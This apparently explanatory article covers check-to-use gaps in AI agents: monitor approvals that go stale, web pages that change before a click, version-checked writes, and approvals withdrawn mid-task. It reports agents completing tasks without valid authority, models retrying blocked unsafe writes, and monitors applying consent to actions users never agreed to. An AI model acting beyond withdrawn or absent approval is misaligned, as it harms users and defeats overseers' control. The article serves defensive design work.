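An action that a monitor correctly approved can still do harm if the facts change before it runs. Suppose an agent is tidying a shared folder and confirms that nobody is using an old spreadsheet. While it reasons for a minute about what to remove, a colleague opens the spreadsheet and starts entering figures. The agent then deletes the spreadsheet, relying on its earlier check.

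The time between checking a fact and acting on it is the *check-to-use gap*, known in computer security as time-of-check to time-of-use. The fact can stop being true during this gap. In ordinary programs, the gap often lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but an agent that reasons between the check and the action can stretch it to seconds or minutes.

### How delay widens the gap

If colleagues open the spreadsheet at random times, once every 20 minutes on average, the chance that someone has opened it within $T$ seconds of the check is

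$$1 - e^{-T/1200}.$$

The risk is 0.4% after 5 seconds, 5% after a minute, and 39% if the agent waits ten minutes for a person to approve the deletion. The agent can avoid most of this risk by reasoning first and checking just before the deletion. But if the check and the deletion are separate tool calls, the model usually has to read the result of the check before it can request the deletion.

A long delay caused the same error in ordinary software at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several programs that update the internet address records of its DynamoDB database. Each program checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One program was then unusually delayed, and by the time it applied its old plan, another program had installed a much newer one, which it overwrote. A clean-up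 process then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database's main entry point in one region. Customers had trouble connecting for nearly three hours, and staff had to correct the records by hand. If the programs had compared plan versions as part of each update, the old plan could not have replaced the newer one.

### Three remedies for office tasks

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured how often agents leave a gap between reading something and relying on it. The study used 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, messaging and office jobs. In 56 of the tasks, one call read something and a later call relied on it being unchanged. The researchers also tried three remedies.

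Rewriting the user's request was meant to steer the agent away from risky plans. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. Rewriting requests reduced the number of risky plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the original requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools.

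A detector checked for pairs of tool calls that GPT-4o had labelled as risky beforehand, using only the tools' descriptions. It recognised 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans. The detector did not use the user's request, which the researchers had considered when they labelled the tasks by hand.

When the detector recognised a pair, the software could replace it with a single *fused* call that reads and acts without returning to the model. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap between reading and acting from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

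With all three remedies, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from eight runs to five if each task ran once. Most of the vulnerabilities remained because rewriting barely changed the plans, and fusing can only help with pairs that the detector recognises. The 8% may also be too low, since the researchers checked the plans by hand after rewriting and still found risky sequences in 53 of the 66. They don't explain the difference, but both percentages may count only what the detector recognised.

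Even a perfect detector would leave some gaps, because code has to do the checking inside a fused call. In one logged run, the agent had already chosen a channel and written its message when the software substituted a call that fetched the channel list again. This helps only if code compares the new list with the one the agent relied on. Code can easily test whether a spreadsheet is open, but a model may be needed to decide whether a colleague's new figures make the spreadsheet worth keeping, and using one reopens the gap.

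### Web pages that change before the click

Browser agents, which operate websites for a user, typically take 5 to 15 seconds to reason about each step, and the page can change during that time. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page, where an advertisement can load over the place the agent is about to click, so that the click opens the advertisement. In other cases the layout stays the same but the data changes. A ticket's price may rise from \$500 to \$700 after the agent has decided to buy it under a \$600 limit, or a one-time login code may expire before the agent submits it.

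The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites. All ten failed every case with changed data or an expired code. Seven also failed every case with a changed layout. The other three identified a button by its place in the page's code rather than its position on the screen, so they could find it after it moved. Finding the right button didn't help them when the price had changed.

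Jiang and colleagues built a defence that uses standard browser features to record changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the agent reasons. Immediately before the action, the software checks this record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added this defence to one of the agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it. When the agent ran without the defence, a warning in its instructions to watch for page changes made no measurable difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

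The gap between the check and the click fell from roughly 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds. The agent's software can't close it completely, because browsers offer no operation that checks a page and clicks in a single step. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding one, so that an agent could attach a condition to a click and the browser would perform the click only if the condition still held.

The defence can also stop an agent unnecessarily, because it may treat a refreshed advertisement as a change. On a page that changes often, the agent may rarely get to act, like a monitor that restarts whenever the scene changes. The defence also doesn't make the agent faster, so it can stop the agent from submitting an expired code but can't complete the login. It monitors only the page, so it would miss a price that had changed on the shop's server but not yet on the screen.

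### Checking at the moment of writing

Unlike browsers, databases and many other services offer *atomic* operations, which combine a check and an action so that no other change can come between them. The simplest kind compares version numbers. The agent's software notes that a file is at version 17 when the agent reads it, and the service accepts the agent's change only if the file is still at version 17.

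*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without this comparison. In a live run of a system that manages approvals for coding agents, one session queued a change to a file. Before that change ran, a second session saved a newer version of the file. Nobody had withdrawn the first session's approval, so its change went ahead and overwrote the newer version. When the researchers tied each approval to a version of the file, the system blocked all 160 conflicting changes in a controlled test.

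The drawback of version numbers is that harmless changes raise them too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several checks on 16 database operations, such as deleting an unused file or granting an approved role. In each trial with a conflict, a second program made a change between the agent's read and its write.

| What the database checks as it writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unsafe writes, share of all trials |
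|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 45.5% |
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| The record has the same version number | 80% | 0% |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 0% |

Checking the conditions gave the best results, but it covers only the conditions someone has listed. In tests with five unlisted dangers, it caught none. In one case, which closely resembles the spreadsheet example, the agent was allowed to delete a file if the file's own record showed that nothing was using it. A new job had just started using the file, but the database stored that fact in a different table.

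Making the delete command also search the other table solved the problem when the database had already saved the new job's entry. But if the database was still saving the entry when the deletion began, the file disappeared in all 100 trials. The deletion was safe every time only when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything else. Locking raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. For the shared spreadsheet, this means the agent's software can't make the deletion safe alone. The colleague's program also has to register that the file is open, in a place where the deletion will check.

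The source of the version number matters too. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the language model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 44% of its requests, and sometimes the wrong number matched the new version. When the software recorded the number itself, there were no unsafe writes.

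These trials forced a change into the gap, which makes a separate check look worse than it would be in normal use. In other trials, 16 programs made changes at random times while the agent paused for 0.3 seconds. When most of the changes were harmful, 66% of attempts without a check were unsafe. With a separate check just before the write, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe in any of the random-timing trials. Checking just before writing prevents nearly all accidental conflicts, even where an atomic operation is unavailable.

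An agent also needs to know why the software blocked its action. Four small open models retried the unsafe write 48% of the time when the software reported only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 1.6% when the software named the failed condition and gave the current value. Larger models may respond better to the vaguer message.

### Consent that doesn't cover the action

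*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that outdated file checks and permissions that last too long have a common cause, which is that software checks an authorization once and then relies on it indefinitely. A user's consent can go out of date in this way, but a monitor can also apply it to something the user never agreed to.

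This second error caused most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes without agreeing to a forced upload that overwrites the shared history. Or the monitor might have treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier as permission for this one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the monitor's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

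Anthropic later gave the monitor facts about the surroundings, which make it easier to judge what the user agreed to. The repository's current status shows what a command would destroy, and an upload that is routine in a private repository could be a leak in a public one. The monitor gets these facts before the action runs but then needs time to reason, and a file that someone edits in that time could still be lost.

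Claude Code also limits how far some approvals extend. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, auto mode trusts the remote repositories set up when the session began. If the agent adds a repository or redirects an existing name to a new address, the monitor treats the destination as external. If another program changes an action after the monitor reviews it, Claude Code can refuse to run the changed action.

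A prohibition can disappear as well. If a user tells the agent not to upload anything before a review, the monitor will block uploads. But the software shortens long conversations and may remove that message. Anthropic therefore recommends a written permission rule for any limit that has to last.

Both kinds of error have occurred in released products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. In one of these, the user approved a command, and the product ran it with extra arguments that had not been shown on the screen. In the other five flaws, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script that the user had agreed to run. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in one product, so the collection doesn't show how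 common these errors are.

### Withdrawing permission in time

A version check can't detect a withdrawn approval. Suppose a manager approves the release of a program, then withdraws approval while the agent is preparing the release. The program's files haven't changed, so the version check passes and the agent releases the program.

Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond when an approval, or a fact behind it, changes during a task. Each model's instructions allowed it to act only while both still held. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with the agent completing the task without authority.

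| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | No notice, but a tool to look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after it had changed in 34 runs, while Sonnet did so in only 12. A timely notice worked for both models. Gemma 4 31B, a less capable model, still went ahead without authority in 10 of its 36 runs with a notice. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 15, but in 12 of those it had made its request before the notice could arrive. Even a careful agent can't respond if approval is withdrawn after its last check, so the service that carries out the action has to check the approval too.

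Two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, did not reread the approval before running an approved action. In one set of LangChain runs, the record changed between the agent's request and its execution, and all 28 writes went through without valid approval. An added check blocked all 28 in matching runs. An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models in the study requested two changes to the same record at once, and both changes were approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, which the second approval did not cover.

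The check has to examine the approval and the version together. Suppose approval A covers version 7 of a record and approval B covers version 8. The record is now at version 8, and the manager has withdrawn B but not A. Software that checks separately for an active approval and a current version could accept approval A with B's version number, even though no active approval covers version 8. Aave's price cap was faulty because it similarly combined a rate from one snapshot with a timestamp from another.

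Permissions can also outlast the job that required them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that gives a coding agent extra permissions for one part of a task and withdraws them when that part ends. In a small test, PORTICO refused all ten later attempts to use those permissions, while a system without withdrawal allowed all ten. The agents completed their tasks equally often with either system.

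### When the approval and the file are in different places

An atomic operation normally works only within one service. If one company's service stores the approvals and another's stores the files, an approval can change after the first service confirms it and before the second one acts. In the forced-timing trials by Zheng's group, this arrangement led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of cases, all from approvals withdrawn in that interval.

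To limit the problem, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a permit for one exact action on one version of a record. The permit works once and expires quickly. The service that stores the record checks the permit and uses it up in the same step as the write. If the manager withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the agent can still act, but only until the permit expires, allowing for small differences between the two services' clocks.

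A shorter permit lifetime reduces that risk but leaves less time to act. In one test, a single program handled 16 requests at once and took a median of 342 milliseconds to use each permit. Almost no requests succeeded when permits lasted 100 milliseconds, but nearly 99% did when permits lasted one second and the requests concerned different records. In another test, where each request had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and more than 95% of requests succeeded within 100 milliseconds. Faster handling lets designers use permits that expire sooner.

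This works only if the second service checks permits. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a prototype that rechecks an agent's permission at the last step, but it keeps its records in one program's memory, where atomic operations are easy. Real providers have their own rules for simultaneous requests and partial failures, so each connection needs its own solution. The system also can't check actions that bypass it, for example when an agent without permission to use a shop's ordering tool opens the shop's website in a browser instead.

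Many outside services don't let an agent attach conditions to a request. If a shop offers only a "buy" button, the agent's software can read the price again just before the click, without another call to the model. If the confirmation then shows a higher price, the software can cancel the order if the shop allows it.
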